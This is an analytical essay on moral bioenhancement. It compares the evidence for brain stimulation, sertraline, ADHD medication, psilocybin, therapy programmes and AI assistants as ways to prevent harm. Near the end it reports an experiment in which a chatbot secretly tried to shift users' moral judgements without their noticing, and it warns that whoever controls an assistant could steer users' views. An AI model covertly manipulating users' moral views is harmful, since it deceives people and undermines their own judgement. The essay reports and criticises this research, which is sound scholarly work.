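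That dispute has little effect on m, because m measures what would happen if a whole population changed, and many tiny cuts can add up to a large one. A more serious limit is that households control only part of total emissions. *Individual consumers and climate change* (O'Garra, 2015) attributes about a third of emissions in the UK and the US to individuals and households. If everyone in such a country cut their household emissions by a quarter, the national total would fall by about 8%. The global benefit could be smaller, since lower demand makes fuel cheaper for everyone else, who may then use more of it.

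Voting can have a much greater effect because a law also binds people whose motives have not changed. For example, a democracy that emits 1 billion tonnes a year might hold a referendum on a carbon tax that would cut its emissions by 40%.

| Effect of stronger motivation | Fall in national emissions |
|---|---|
| One person in five cuts household emissions by a quarter | Under 2% |
| Everyone cuts household emissions by a quarter | About 8% |
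| Support for the tax rises from 30% to 35% | None |
| Support for the tax rises from 47% to 52% | 40% |

The same change of heart in 5% of voters achieves either nothing or five times as much as universal private restraint, depending on whether it changes the referendum result. A single vote can be worth casting because it too might decide the result. If it had a one in 10 million chance of doing so, it would cut emissions by an expected 40 tonnes for every year the tax lasted, more than twice the voter's own annual emissions. The expected cut would be smaller in an ordinary election, because the winner might not introduce the tax. If only one winner in four did, it would be 10 tonnes a year.

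Persson and Savulescu doubt that most voters in rich democracies will support laws that force them to make sacrifices for poor people abroad and future generations unless voters' attitudes change. Opinion polls seem to contradict this. In 2015, 78% of people polled in 40 countries wanted their government to sign a new international agreement to cut emissions, even though only 54% considered climate change a very serious problem. If support is already that high, raising it further may not achieve much, and the obstacle to cutting emissions may be industrial lobbying or rivalry between governments.

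But supporting a treaty in an opinion poll requires no sacrifice, and the pollsters did not ask how much people would give up. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, with just over 40% in favour each time. In 2024, about 62% voted to keep the state's existing carbon market. The three proposals differed, so the results are an imperfect measure of motivation, but they suggest that support for a costly climate policy can change a great deal without biomedical help.

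Winning the vote in one country would still leave most of the problem unsolved. The imaginary democracy produces only a thirty-sixth of the world's emissions, so its tax would reduce the global total by about 1%. Other countries would have to act too, and they differ in wealth, in past emissions and in how much they stand to lose. It is also hard to check whether governments keep their promises, or to punish those that don't. In China, the largest emitter, voters cannot change the government. Better-motivated citizens might make an agreement easier to reach, but their governments would still have to trust one another.

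The size of the sacrifice matters as well. Broome argues that governments could remove the waste that climate change causes without any sacrifice by the present generation, although he thinks some sacrifice would be better. An emitter who saves 40 units by imposing costs of 100 on other people wastes 60, and a suitable arrangement could avoid that waste and share the gain so that nobody loses. In 2012, Persson and Savulescu doubted that technology alone would solve the problem, since clean cars would stay expensive until people bought them, and people would not buy them at those prices. Solar panels and batteries have since become far cheaper, partly because governments subsidized the early buyers.

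Cheaper technology can make moral motivation either more or less important. In the herdsmen example, increasing a man's concern for his neighbours from 0.1 to 0.4 had no effect when an extra cow brought him 10 units. If the cow brought him only 5, he would not add it once his concern rose above about 0.21, so the same increase would change his decision. If it brought him less than 1, he would not add it even if he had no concern for his neighbours.

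## What the biomedical means have been shown to do

In the herdsmen example, the rise in a man's concern for his neighbours was an assumption. Only experiments can show whether a drug or device could produce such a rise, and how much harm it would prevent. Their results are evidence about e, the proportion by which an intervention reduces the preventable harm caused by the people who receive it.

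Researchers can seldom measure e separately from m. Nobody can tell which of a man's assaults stronger motives would have prevented, so researchers count all of them, and the result reflects the product of m and e. In the earlier example, stronger motivation would avert 30% of the harm, and the drug reduced that part by a fifth. If the same 30% applied to the people taking the drug, the total harm they cause would fall by 6%. The drug would be better than doing nothing if total harm fell by 4%, and better than street lighting if it fell by about 7.5%. The effect of a worthwhile drug may therefore be too small to detect easily.

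### How to judge an intervention

In her 2022 review, Kudlek proposed three requirements for moral bioenhancement. It should be coherent, feasible and effective, it should not conflict with fundamental moral values, and it should be compatible with equality and justice. She thinks that meeting them would seriously challenge the assumption that all such interventions are wrong, but would not guarantee that an intervention is permissible.

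She applies the requirements to Jane, who is planning a terrorist attack and decides to have her altruism and sense of justice strengthened. The intervention is effective only if Jane recognizes that the attack would be wrong and calls it off. If she instead becomes more devoted to her cause, the intervention has backfired, even though it strengthened her motives. The requirement about values concerns whether her later conduct fits widely accepted norms, and some philosophers would also ask whether she deserves credit for it. The requirement about justice concerns, for example, whether anyone forced her to have the treatment or stigmatized her for having it.

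Calculating harm requires a simpler test of effectiveness, which is whether the drug changes what people do. If a drug left Jane convinced that the attack was justified but too listless to carry it out, it would fail Kudlek's test but still save the victims. Laboratory experiments usually don't measure such conduct directly.

### Brain stimulation

By 2016 researchers had published dozens of experiments in which they passed weak currents or magnetic pulses through people's skulls and tested their moral behaviour. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (Darby and Pascual-Leone, 2017) reviewed 48 of them and found no single moral capacity that stimulation could strengthen. In one experiment, a current over the right prefrontal cortex led people to offer a partner more money when the partner could punish a low offer, but less when the partner could not. Darby and Pascual-Leone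 also warned that journals favour positive results, so the published experiments probably make stimulation look more effective than it is.

A recent experiment came closer to measuring altruism itself. In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) asked students in Zurich to play a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to share money and the other has no say. Each student made 540 choices between two ways of dividing tokens with an anonymous partner, and the researchers paid out a random selection of them at half a Swiss franc a token. In some choices the partner would end up with more than the student under either option, and in others with less. The analysis covered only the choices in which helping the partner cost the student something, about 312 per student.

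An earlier study by the same group had found that people tended to be more altruistic if a frontal and a parietal region of their brains oscillated closely in step in the high-frequency gamma band. Hu and colleagues tried to produce this pattern by applying alternating currents to both regions at 72 cycles a second. For comparison, they also used a current at 12 cycles a second, in the alpha band, and a sham in which the current ran for only two seconds in every 27. Every student received all three in short blocks, without knowing which was which.

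The 44 students in the analysis chose the altruistic option 16% of the time under gamma stimulation, 15% under the sham and 14% under alpha stimulation. Hu and colleagues write that altruism can be "substantially enhanced", which is hard to reconcile with a difference of one percentage point between gamma stimulation and the sham.

The evidence for even this small difference is borderline. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the stimulation had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. The p-values were 0.028 against the sham and 0.032 against alpha stimulation, but these are from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed tests would roughly double them. The 95% confidence intervals, which give the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, just include zero.

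Hu and colleagues also estimated how much weight each student gave to the partner's tokens, with the weights on the two players' tokens adding up to 1. The average weight on the partner was 0.15 under gamma stimulation and 0.13 under the other two conditions. The statistical evidence for this change was stronger than for the change in the students' choices, and it looks like a change in motivation, not just in self-control. In terms of the herdsmen example, the students' concern for a stranger was about 0.18 of their concern for themselves under gamma stimulation, up from about 0.15. Even a herdsman who would get only 5 units from an extra cow would still add it, because his concern for the others would have to reach about 0.21 before he refrained.

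More altruism does not always mean more justice, either. The increase appeared mainly when the partner was better off. Altruistic choices rose from 10% to 12% in that situation, although the difference between the two situations was not statistically significant. In those choices, an altruistic student took less so that a richer partner could have more, which widened the gap between them. Such a choice would add to total well-being only if the partner gained more than the student lost.

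The students made their choices during the stimulation sessions, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would have lasted until they got home. The researchers also did not record brain activity during the stimulation, so they cannot confirm that the currents affected the brain as intended.

### Sertraline and violent reoffending

Sertraline is a common antidepressant that strengthens the effects of serotonin, a chemical messenger that earlier research had linked with impulsive aggression. In a small pilot study without a placebo group, impulsive men with violent records became less impulsive, irritable and angry after three months on the drug. *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025) reports a later placebo-controlled trial in New South Wales with 630 highly impulsive men, each of whom had at least two convictions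 for violence.

All the men took sertraline for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 319 of them to continue with it for a year and 311 to take a placebo, without telling the men or the staff who was taking which. Within 12 months, 72 men in the sertraline group and 70 in the placebo group had committed a violent offence that led to a conviction.

| Offence leading to conviction | Period | Sertraline | Placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
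|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 12 months | 22.6% | 22.5% | 1.00 (0.75 to 1.34) |
| Domestic violence | 12 months | 19.1% | 24.8% | 0.77 (0.57 to 1.04) |
| Violence | 24 months | 34.5% | 33.4% | 1.03 (0.83 to 1.28) |
| Domestic violence | 24 months | 28.2% | 35.7% | 0.79 (0.63 to 0.99) |

A relative risk of 1.00 means that men in the two groups were equally likely to offend violently. But the confidence interval runs from a reduction of a quarter to an increase of a third, so the trial does not rule out effects large enough to matter. A drug that reduced violent offending by 6% would have lowered the rate only from 22.5% to about 21.2%. A trial would need nearly 30,000 men to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

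Many of the men also stopped taking their tablets. Adherence fell to 58% after ten weeks and to about 25% after a year, although the researchers had planned for only 3.8% of the men not to comply. The researchers could still track convictions among the dropouts through state records, but the dropouts would have diluted any effect. If sertraline prevented 40% of the violent offences by men who were taking it, but those men would otherwise have committed only half of their group's offences, the group's total would fall by 20%, which is within the confidence interval for the first year.

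This dilution makes it harder for scientists to learn what sertraline does to the brain, but a government needs to take it into account, because a drug that most men stop taking within a year will not prevent much violence, however well it works in those who keep taking it.

The trial also measured only the effect of adding sertraline to substantial other support. Both groups had regular contact with nurses, psychologists and psychiatrists, who could refer them to housing and employment services, and this support may itself have reduced offending.

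The results for domestic violence are more encouraging. Over 24 months, the sertraline group had about seven fewer offenders per hundred men. If the drug caused that difference, it would be a large benefit from a cheap tablet. However, Butler and colleagues had planned to compare domestic violence at 12 months, when the difference was not statistically significant, and added the 24-month comparison afterwards. Researchers who can choose among several outcomes and periods are more likely to find a difference that is due to chance. In the second year, the gap was wider among men who had stayed in the trial (7.8% against 13.8%) than among those who had left (13.7% against 14.9%). An effective drug would produce this pattern, but men who stay in a trial for more than a year also differ from men who leave.

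It is also odd that domestic violence fell while violence as a whole did not. This may be partly because the domestic category includes breaches of protection orders and damage to property, and only about half of its offences also counted as violent. The reduction may have been mostly in the offences that did not. Preventing a man from turning up at his former partner's door is still well worth doing, and the finding deserves its own trial.

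Butler and colleagues did not measure altruism or a sense of justice, and they found no sign in their questionnaires that sertraline improved self-control. After 22 weeks, impulsivity scores had fallen by about 18 points in the sertraline group and 19 in the placebo group, and scores for anger and irritability had fallen by 25 in both. Fewer than half of the men provided these scores, so the results are a rough guide at best. But the large improvement on placebo shows that a pilot study without a placebo group can easily mislead.

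### ADHD medication and crime

The most promising figures on recorded behaviour come from drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), especially methylphenidate (Ritalin). In *ADHD drug treatment and risk of suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidental injuries*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) followed 148,581 people in Sweden for up to two years after a new diagnosis. Their analysis of crime covered the 89,672 who were at least 15, the age of criminal responsibility.

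Nobody had assigned these people to treatment at random, so the researchers used a method called target trial emulation. They described the trial they would have liked to run, in which some people start medication within three months of diagnosis and stay on it while others never start. They then imitated that trial with national records. They made two copies of each person's record and assigned one to each plan. When a person departed from a plan, for example by stopping the medication, the researchers dropped the copy assigned to that plan from the analysis. They gave extra weight to the remaining people who most resembled those they had dropped, in traits such as age, education, other diagnoses and past offences.

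People following the medication plan had 65.1 first convictions per 1,000 person-years (the equivalent of tracking 1,000 people for one year), compared with 76.1 among people following the plan without medication. After adjustment, the rate was 13% lower with medication. A "first" conviction means the first after diagnosis, and over a third of the people in this analysis already had a criminal record. When Zhang and colleagues also counted repeated offences, the rate was 25% lower with medication.

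If medication caused the whole difference, treating about 90 people for a year would prevent one first conviction. Both reductions are well above the 7.5% needed for the hypothetical drug to be better than street lighting, although that example assumed the people taking the drug caused half of the harm.

The medication may not have caused the whole difference, because the people who started it were already better placed. For example, 7.8% of them had a substance use disorder, compared with 11.5% of those who did not start. The weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records. Two young men might have identical records, but only one has a mother who makes him collect his prescription and keeps him at home on Saturday nights. If he gets into less trouble, his mother's effect may be wrongly attributed to the medication. Zhang and colleagues accept that unmeasured factors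 such as ADHD severity, genetic predispositions and lifestyle may still affect their results.

As a check, they compared the groups on type 1 diabetes, which ADHD medication should not affect, and found no significant difference. That makes some kinds of bias less likely. But a watchful mother does little to prevent type 1 diabetes, so the check could easily miss the confounding that matters most for crime.

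Li, Coghill and colleagues (2025), in *Increased Prescribing of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Medication and Real-World Outcomes Over Time*, dealt with such differences by comparing the same Swedish patients on and off medication. From 2006 to 2010, patients' crime rates were 27% lower while they were taking it. Genes and upbringing cannot explain this, since they stay the same, but a crisis such as losing a home could, if it led someone both to stop taking medication and to start stealing.

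By 2016 to 2020, when the share of the population taking the medication was about four times as large, the difference had shrunk to 16%. The downward trend was no longer statistically significant once Li and colleagues matched later patients to earlier ones by age and sex, so the decline may mostly reflect a changing mix of patients, who now include more women. Either way, if a policy extended such drugs to still more people, the average effect in today's patients may be a poor guide to the effect in the next group.

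A randomized trial can remove these doubts about confounding. Asherson, Johansson and colleagues (2023) gave methylphenidate or a placebo to 200 male prisoners with ADHD, aged 16 to 25, in London and Scotland (*Randomised controlled trial of the short-term effects of osmotic-release oral system methylphenidate*). After eight weeks, the drug had made no significant difference to the prisoners' symptoms, their attitudes to violence, their behaviour as reported by prison officers or the number of serious incidents recorded. An earlier study of 121 young offenders had found a very large improvement in symptoms, but like the sertraline pilot it had no placebo group. A Swedish trial with 30 prisoners had a placebo group and also found a large benefit.

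The prison trial does not refute the Swedish register studies, because it lasted only two months and the men on methylphenidate took less than half of their prescribed doses. Still, Asherson and colleagues concluded that their findings do not support routine treatment for young men in prison, who have done more harm than most people.

### Does it matter whether motives changed?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that medication reduces crime by making people less impulsive and more attentive. Conviction records don't measure whether anyone also came to care more about other people. A drug that only improved self-control would not be a moral enhancement under Persson and Savulescu's strict definition. But Streicher, Register and colleagues mention in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025) that methylphenidate could arguably count as a moral enhancer for someone whose lack of self-control is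 liable to cause harm.

A drug for impulse control could still support Kudlek's claim, since a harm calculation counts only conduct. But whether the drug changed motives matters for predicting its other effects. Self-control serves whatever aims a person already has. It could help the father with the phone but not the commuter with the wallet, and it might make a patient fraudster more successful. Most of the harms that Persson and Savulescu emphasize, such as neglect of the distant poor and of future generations, do not come from acting in haste. We can therefore infer very little from a fall in convictions among people with ADHD about whether any drug would increase foreign aid or help a carbon tax win a vote. Stronger altruism might do both, but the only evidence here of stronger altruism is a change of one choice in a hundred in a laboratory game.

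### Psychedelics

Some advocates now place more hope in psychedelics such as psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Increasing one trait can do harm, as when misplaced empathy for an abuser stops someone from dealing with the abuse. Streicher and colleagues describe the bioethicist Brian Earp's proposal that a moral enhancer should instead help a person respond well in many kinds of situation. Psychedelics might do this by loosening fixed habits of thought. Kudlek considered a related idea, improving people's control over when they feel and act on empathy. Kudlek found this more plausible than simply adding empathy, but "overly speculative" given the evidence.

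Supporters usually propose voluntary use alongside psychotherapy or a spiritual practice. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, for example, presents psychedelics as an aid to moral reflection that leaves people room to engage with reasons. If they work this way, a trial of the drug alone would not measure the proposed intervention's effect, and the cost of the intervention would have to include the therapist's time.

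The evidence so far is mostly self-reported. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial in which 89 healthy volunteers took a single dose of psilocybin, at one of two levels, or a placebo. Twelve weeks later, the volunteers rated how much their concern for others had changed, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was 0.66 after the higher dose, 0.53 after the lower one and 0.15 after the placebo.

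Those ratings may reflect what the volunteers expected, since people can often tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, and over a third of these volunteers had used psilocybin before. On a standard personality questionnaire, the psilocybin groups became no more agreeable than the placebo group. *Catalyst for change*, a systematic review of psilocybin research, includes a placebo-controlled study in which the drug increased emotional empathy but did not affect moral decisions.

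*Health-related behavioral changes following the use of psychedelics in naturalistic settings* reports that psychedelic researchers have paid little attention to violence and crime, despite some promising results. There is no basis yet for giving psychedelics a value of e. They may add to S, the harm the policy itself causes, because they can make people more suggestible. A dishonest therapist or a charismatic leader could exploit that, and might use the drug to attach people to a harmful cause.

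### What "available" can mean today

A government choosing between policies compares their results, and a result is an option only if there is some way to bring it about. Doctors can already prescribe sertraline and methylphenidate, but a government has no good reason to expect that distributing sertraline would reduce violent crime. Making a population much more altruistic or more just is not yet an option, because nobody has shown how to do it.

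ADHD medication is the strongest candidate for an available means of preventing harm, but health services already prescribe it for reasons unrelated to moral enhancement. Any crime that it prevents in existing patients would also be prevented under "doing nothing", so only its effects on additional patients would count as benefits of a new policy. Treating more people with undiagnosed ADHD might well be worthwhile for their own sake, and a fall in crime would be a further benefit, but this is an argument for better psychiatric care rather than for moral enhancement.

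A government could also pay for research, such as a larger trial of sertraline for domestic violence. That could be the best policy, but Kudlek's claim is about preventing harm urgently, and research is slow. Butler and colleagues took almost eight years to recruit their 630 men and published their results 12 years after the first man joined.

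## How the rival means compare

Kudlek ranks moral bioenhancement above three alternatives, giving different reasons in each case. Her main objection to traditional means is that they take too long, but drug research is also slow, which is a problem for her argument.

Kudlek rejects the status quo because problems such as environmental damage will get worse if nobody acts. She suggests that we may need biomedical enhancement just to keep our current quality of life. She thinks traditional means, such as upbringing and moral education, are too slow for urgent problems, and would be enough only if people already had a good deal of moral motivation. Cognitive enhancement might work sooner, but people who know what is right do not always do it. She also thinks it is easier to abuse than moral enhancement, since someone who becomes cleverer may gain at other people's expense, whereas someone who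 becomes kinder mostly benefits others.

These are reasonable worries, but Kudlek holds the alternatives to a stricter standard. She assumes that moral bioenhancement would achieve its aims but judges moral education by its record, a comparison that would favor bioenhancement over almost any existing school. It would be fairer to compare what each can do today, or what each might do after decades of well-funded research. Only the first comparison is much use for preventing harm urgently.

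Some harms will shrink even under the status quo. A government that adopts no new policy still runs schools, courts and probation services, and engineers keep making solar panels cheaper.

### Speed

Persson and Savulescu argue that people have improved very little morally since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, at least compared with how much technology has improved. But they also quote Steven Pinker's estimate that 20th-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society. The death rate therefore fell by 95% without any moral drug. The fall took many generations, however, and Persson and Savulescu reply that a single war with modern weapons could now wipe out all life on Earth.

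Traditional means also include programmes that last only weeks or months. Therapists can start one as soon as it has funding, but Persson and Savulescu admit that a drug that strengthens moral motives may arrive too late.

Suppose a therapy programme averts 5 units of harm a year starting now, while a drug will avert 12 units a year but will not be ready for 20 years. The drug's total will overtake the therapy's only after about 34 years, when each has averted roughly 170 units. The therapy is therefore the better choice for preventing harm over the next three decades, even though the drug will avert more than twice as much each year once it is ready.

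Therapy is quicker to start, but drugs may spread faster because a factory can make tablets for millions of people, whereas a therapy programme needs trained staff for every small group. Researchers have now run several trials to test whether therapy works.

### Therapy for men on probation

Antisocial personality disorder is a lasting pattern of impulsive, irresponsible and often criminal behaviour. People with the disorder often find it hard to "mentalise", or understand what they and others are thinking and feeling. In the Mentalization for Offending Adult Males (MOAM) trial, researchers recruited 313 men with the disorder who were on probation in England and Wales. All the men had ordinary probation, and the researchers randomly assigned 157 of them to also have a year of mentalisation-based therapy, with weekly group sessions and monthly individual sessions.

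Assessors rated the men's aggression without knowing who had been in therapy. The average score at the start was 158 in the therapy group and 169 in the other group. After a year, according to the National Elf Service's *Mentalisation-based therapy for anti-social personality disorder shows promise*, the therapy group's adjusted score was about 74 points lower than the other group's (95% confidence interval 33 to 114). A year after the therapy ended, the gap had narrowed to 25 points and was no longer statistically significant.

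The results for crime were less encouraging. Over three years, the two groups offended at the same rate (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.20), although the therapy group's rate was 46% lower in the third year. Tavistock and Portman's *A breakthrough for treating antisocial personality disorder*, from the health trust whose clinic helped to develop the treatment, highlights a 58% reduction in major offences in that year but does not give the three-year total. Since the groups were level overall, the therapy group must have done somewhat worse in the first two years. One possible reason is that the men without therapy spent more time in prison, where they had less opportunity to offend.

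The researchers also obtained aggression scores at 12 months for only half of the therapy group and 44% of the other group. If the most aggressive men in the therapy group were the hardest to find, the therapy will look more effective than it was. Men who often attended therapy were less likely to reoffend, but the National Elf Service points out that they may have been more motivated from the start.

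Therapy reduced aggression in MOAM, while sertraline did no better than placebo in its trial, but therapy had an easier test. In the sertraline trial, both groups became much less angry, including the men on placebo. The men in MOAM knew whether they were having therapy, and the others were not given a dummy version, so attention and hope may explain part of the gap between the groups. This doesn't matter to a government that wants calmer men on probation, since attention is part of what it would be paying for. Neither treatment made a difference to crime overall.

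The therapy was at least inexpensive. *Cost-effectiveness of a mentalisation-based treatment for antisocial personality disorder in males* (Barrett, Simes and colleagues, 2026) puts its cost at about £826 a man. The public services each man used and the offences he committed cost around £40,000 over two years, so the therapy would pay for itself if it reduced those costs by about 2%.

Total costs were about £2,000 lower in the therapy group, who spent an average of 4.5 months in custody, compared with 7 in the other group. Those figures come from the 53 men with complete records, only 17% of the total. After adjustment, the confidence interval runs from a saving of £18,500 to an extra cost of £15,500. When Barrett and colleagues used statistical methods to fill in the missing data, the therapy group was cheaper in 64% of their simulations. That is not far from even odds, though they describe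 it as a high likelihood that the therapy is cost-effective.

### Support without a drug

Perhaps regular attention from professionals reduces violence whatever treatment comes with it. In the sertraline trial, the men on placebo had weekly telephone calls, appointments every four weeks and a 24-hour crisis line, and staff sometimes went to court with them. In *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation*, Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared 285 of these men with 149 others who entered the trial's opening phase, when everyone took sertraline, but left before the researchers assigned them to a group.

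The researchers used each man's criminal record, psychiatric history and questionnaire scores to estimate how many offences the men on placebo would have committed if they had left the trial too. They concluded that staying was associated with 19 fewer violent offences per hundred men over 12 months (confidence interval 4 to 38). For domestic violence, the difference was 37 offences per hundred men. If the support caused these differences, it prevented over a third of the violent offences, and staff could offer the same support without waiting for a new drug.

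But the men who stayed were not a random sample. Of the 166 men who left at this stage, 75 lost contact with the researchers and 26 lost interest. A man who keeps his appointments for four weeks probably has a more settled home and a stronger wish to change than one who disappears, so he would probably commit fewer offences even if nobody telephoned him. Akpanekpo and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not directly measure motivation or stability.

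Another 12 men left for reasons connected with an offence. The researchers counted offences from screening, so an offence that ended a man's participation could count against the comparison group. The men on placebo had by definition got through the opening phase without being removed.

Akpanekpo and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain their result. A characteristic associated with both staying in the trial and avoiding violence, by a factor of about 2.6 each, could account for the whole estimate. Factors of only about 1.2 could make it statistically insignificant. A general tendency to turn up could easily be that strongly associated with both.

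In MOAM, researchers randomly assigned men to a year of extra sessions and found no overall difference in offending. This is only a partial check, because men on probation already see an official regularly and may gain less from further contact. A trial that randomly varied the amount of support would be much more informative and would need no new medicine.

### Therapy and cash in Liberia

The most impressive results for a traditional programme come from Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. In *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) followed 999 men whom recruiters had approached because they seemed to be involved in crime and violence. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice harmful automatic thoughts and practise reacting differently. For eight weeks, groups of 20 men met three times a week to work on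 controlling anger, planning ahead and living as ordinary members of society. Most facilitators were former fighters or criminals.

The researchers used public draws to decide who would be offered therapy and who would receive $200 in cash, so some men got both and some got neither. They combined seven measures, including theft, drug selling, fighting and domestic abuse, into an index of antisocial behaviour. The table compares each group with the men who got neither, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the men's scores varied). A negative number means less antisocial behaviour.

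| Offer | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Cash | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

After ten years, the effect of therapy with cash was statistically significant, and the effect of therapy alone narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.059). Men who had received neither reported 1.8 thefts or robberies a fortnight, and men who had received both reported about half as many. Blattman and colleagues surveyed 30 scholars who had cited the one-year results, and almost all of them predicted that therapy alone would have no effect after ten years.

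Blattman and colleagues estimate that therapy with cash prevented at least 200 thefts and robberies per man. The whole package cost $530 per man, so preventing each crime would have cost less than $3. Nobody measured the effect between the first year and the tenth, and the estimate assumes that it held steady over that time. The quarter of men who had been most antisocial at the start improved a great deal, while the effect on the rest was close to zero.

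All these results depend on what the men told interviewers, since Liberia has no usable crime records. After the one-year survey, local researchers spent several days getting to know 240 of the men and found no sign that those who had received therapy were hiding more than the others. That is reassuring, but this check took place nine years before the final survey. In MOAM, the therapy group's aggression ratings fell without an overall reduction in recorded offences, which is another reason for caution. In Chicago, a school programme using similar methods roughly halved arrests while it lasted, but most of the effect disappeared soon afterwards.

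The comparison group also improved, as in the sertraline trial. Their thefts and robberies fell from 5.7 to 1.8 every two weeks within a year, probably because recruiters had found many of them at an unusually bad time in their lives.

As with ADHD medication, it is not clear that anyone's moral motives became stronger. Men who received therapy and cash became more patient, and there was weaker evidence that their self-control improved. But Blattman and colleagues found no clear change in the men's identity and values, which are hard to measure.

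The trial also casts doubt on Kudlek's view that traditional means depend on people who are already well motivated. The recruiters sought out robbers and drug dealers, yet 95% of the men offered therapy attended at least the first week. Kudlek has a better case on larger problems. Eight weeks of practice at controlling anger probably won't lead people to vote for a carbon tax, but none of the drug trials measured that kind of behaviour.

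### Cognitive enhancement

John Harris expects much more from cognitive enhancement than Kudlek does. In a passage that Persson and Savulescu quote, he calls it irrational to prefer moral enhancement to cognitive enhancement, which he expects to help people cope with "literally anything". His main example is racism, which depends partly on false beliefs. Harris thinks education and reasoning have already worked so well that only a minority of the world's people are still virulently racist.

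Persson and Savulescu accept that knowledge helps but doubt it is enough. People who know that racism is unfounded may still feel hostile to outsiders, and Persson and Savulescu suspect that this hostility can turn violent again when resources become scarce. They also mention drugs that lower the sex drive of people who are sexually attracted to children. These drugs reduce the risk of abuse more than any improvement in reasoning would. The example supports biomedical treatment, but the drugs work by weakening a dangerous desire, so it provides little evidence about the value of strengthening altruism.

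Each side is right about some people. The employer who sincerely thinks his cleaner's wage is fair needs better judgement, but the commuter who leaves the wallet on the seat does not. The best remedy depends on how much harm each kind of person causes, which nobody has measured.

Persson and Savulescu also objected that cognitive enhancement could speed up science and so give malicious people better weapons. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, replied that the same scientific progress might make moral enhancement possible. If Fenton is right, holding back cognitive enhancement would make the world safer from new weapons but could also delay moral enhancement.

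In their 2011 reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu say they never wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They say this would hardly be coherent, since faster science may be necessary to find the means of moral enhancement in time. They recommend pursuing both and directing some of the extra research towards moral bioenhancement. This is a sensible answer, but it makes cognitive enhancement a step towards moral bioenhancement rather than a rival to it, so a fair estimate of the whole plan would have to include the dangers of cognitive enhancement. If cleverer scientists made a new weapon possible in ten years and a moral drug possible in thirty, the plan would add twenty years of danger before it offered any protection.

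The same drug can serve as both kinds of enhancement. Methylphenidate, which some students take to help them concentrate, is also one of the ADHD drugs associated with fewer convictions in Sweden. Kudlek's worry about abuse would apply to it under either label.

### AI assistants

Conversations with AI systems might also improve people's moral judgement, and hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) describes several proposals for "artificial moral assistants". One kind would decide what is right on the user's behalf. Critics object that people disagree about ethics, so somebody would have to choose the assistant's principles, and that users might lose the habit of thinking for themselves. A second kind would apply the user's own principles. This avoids that choice, but could make a person with bad principles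 act on them more consistently. A third, "Socratic" kind would discuss the relevant considerations and leave the decision to the user.

Galatolo and colleagues favour assistants that explain their reasoning, and tested how well freely available language models could do this. The quality varied a good deal, although models have improved considerably since then. Even excellent reasoning would prevent harm only if it affected the people who heard it.

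Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested part of this with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated the immorality of events, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 to 9. They then discussed four events with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5, and for a stricter view if it was below 5.

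When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings after neutral conversations hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which suggests they did not notice the attempt to influence them.

Some of this change could have happened without persuasion. People who give an unusually high rating one day tend to give a lower one the next time, and unusually low ratings tend to be followed by higher ones. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to drift anyway. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this, because the ratings for those events started near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, but a better design would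 choose the direction of persuasion at random.

Even if the chatbot caused all of the change in the ratings, those ratings are judgements, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone became more eager to do right or acted differently. Even the participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers, a closely related judgement, changed only slightly and inconsistently. A chatbot might persuade the employer that his cleaner's wage is unfair, and he might still not raise it. The commuter already disapproves of her own behaviour, so judging it more strictly would not help her.

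The experiment also showed that the same chatbot could make people stricter about some wrongs and more lenient about others, depending on its instructions. A company or government that controlled a popular assistant could reach far more people than any therapist, and could worsen their judgement as easily as improve it.

An AI system could instead restrict what its users do and leave their motives alone. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) analyse a mathematical model in which people use AI agents to deal with one another. Some people are selfish, and others are willing to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Anyone can choose a "moral" agent that cannot cheat. Others can see this choice, which reassures willing cooperators and makes cooperation possible where mistrust would have prevented it. But selfish people can exploit anyone who uses a moral agent,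 so they do better, their share of the population grows, and eventually nobody chooses the moral agent.

This is a theoretical result about selection over a long period, so it isn't evidence of what will happen. In one version of the model, people can refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a moral agent, and the disadvantage to cooperators can then disappear. Still, the model illustrates how a policy could improve conduct at first but eventually weaken the motives it depends on.

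### Complements and substitutes

Most of these methods are compatible, so a government could use several. Two methods are substitutes if each leaves less for the other to do, and complements if each makes the other more effective. The Liberian trial is unusually helpful here because it tested therapy and cash separately and together.

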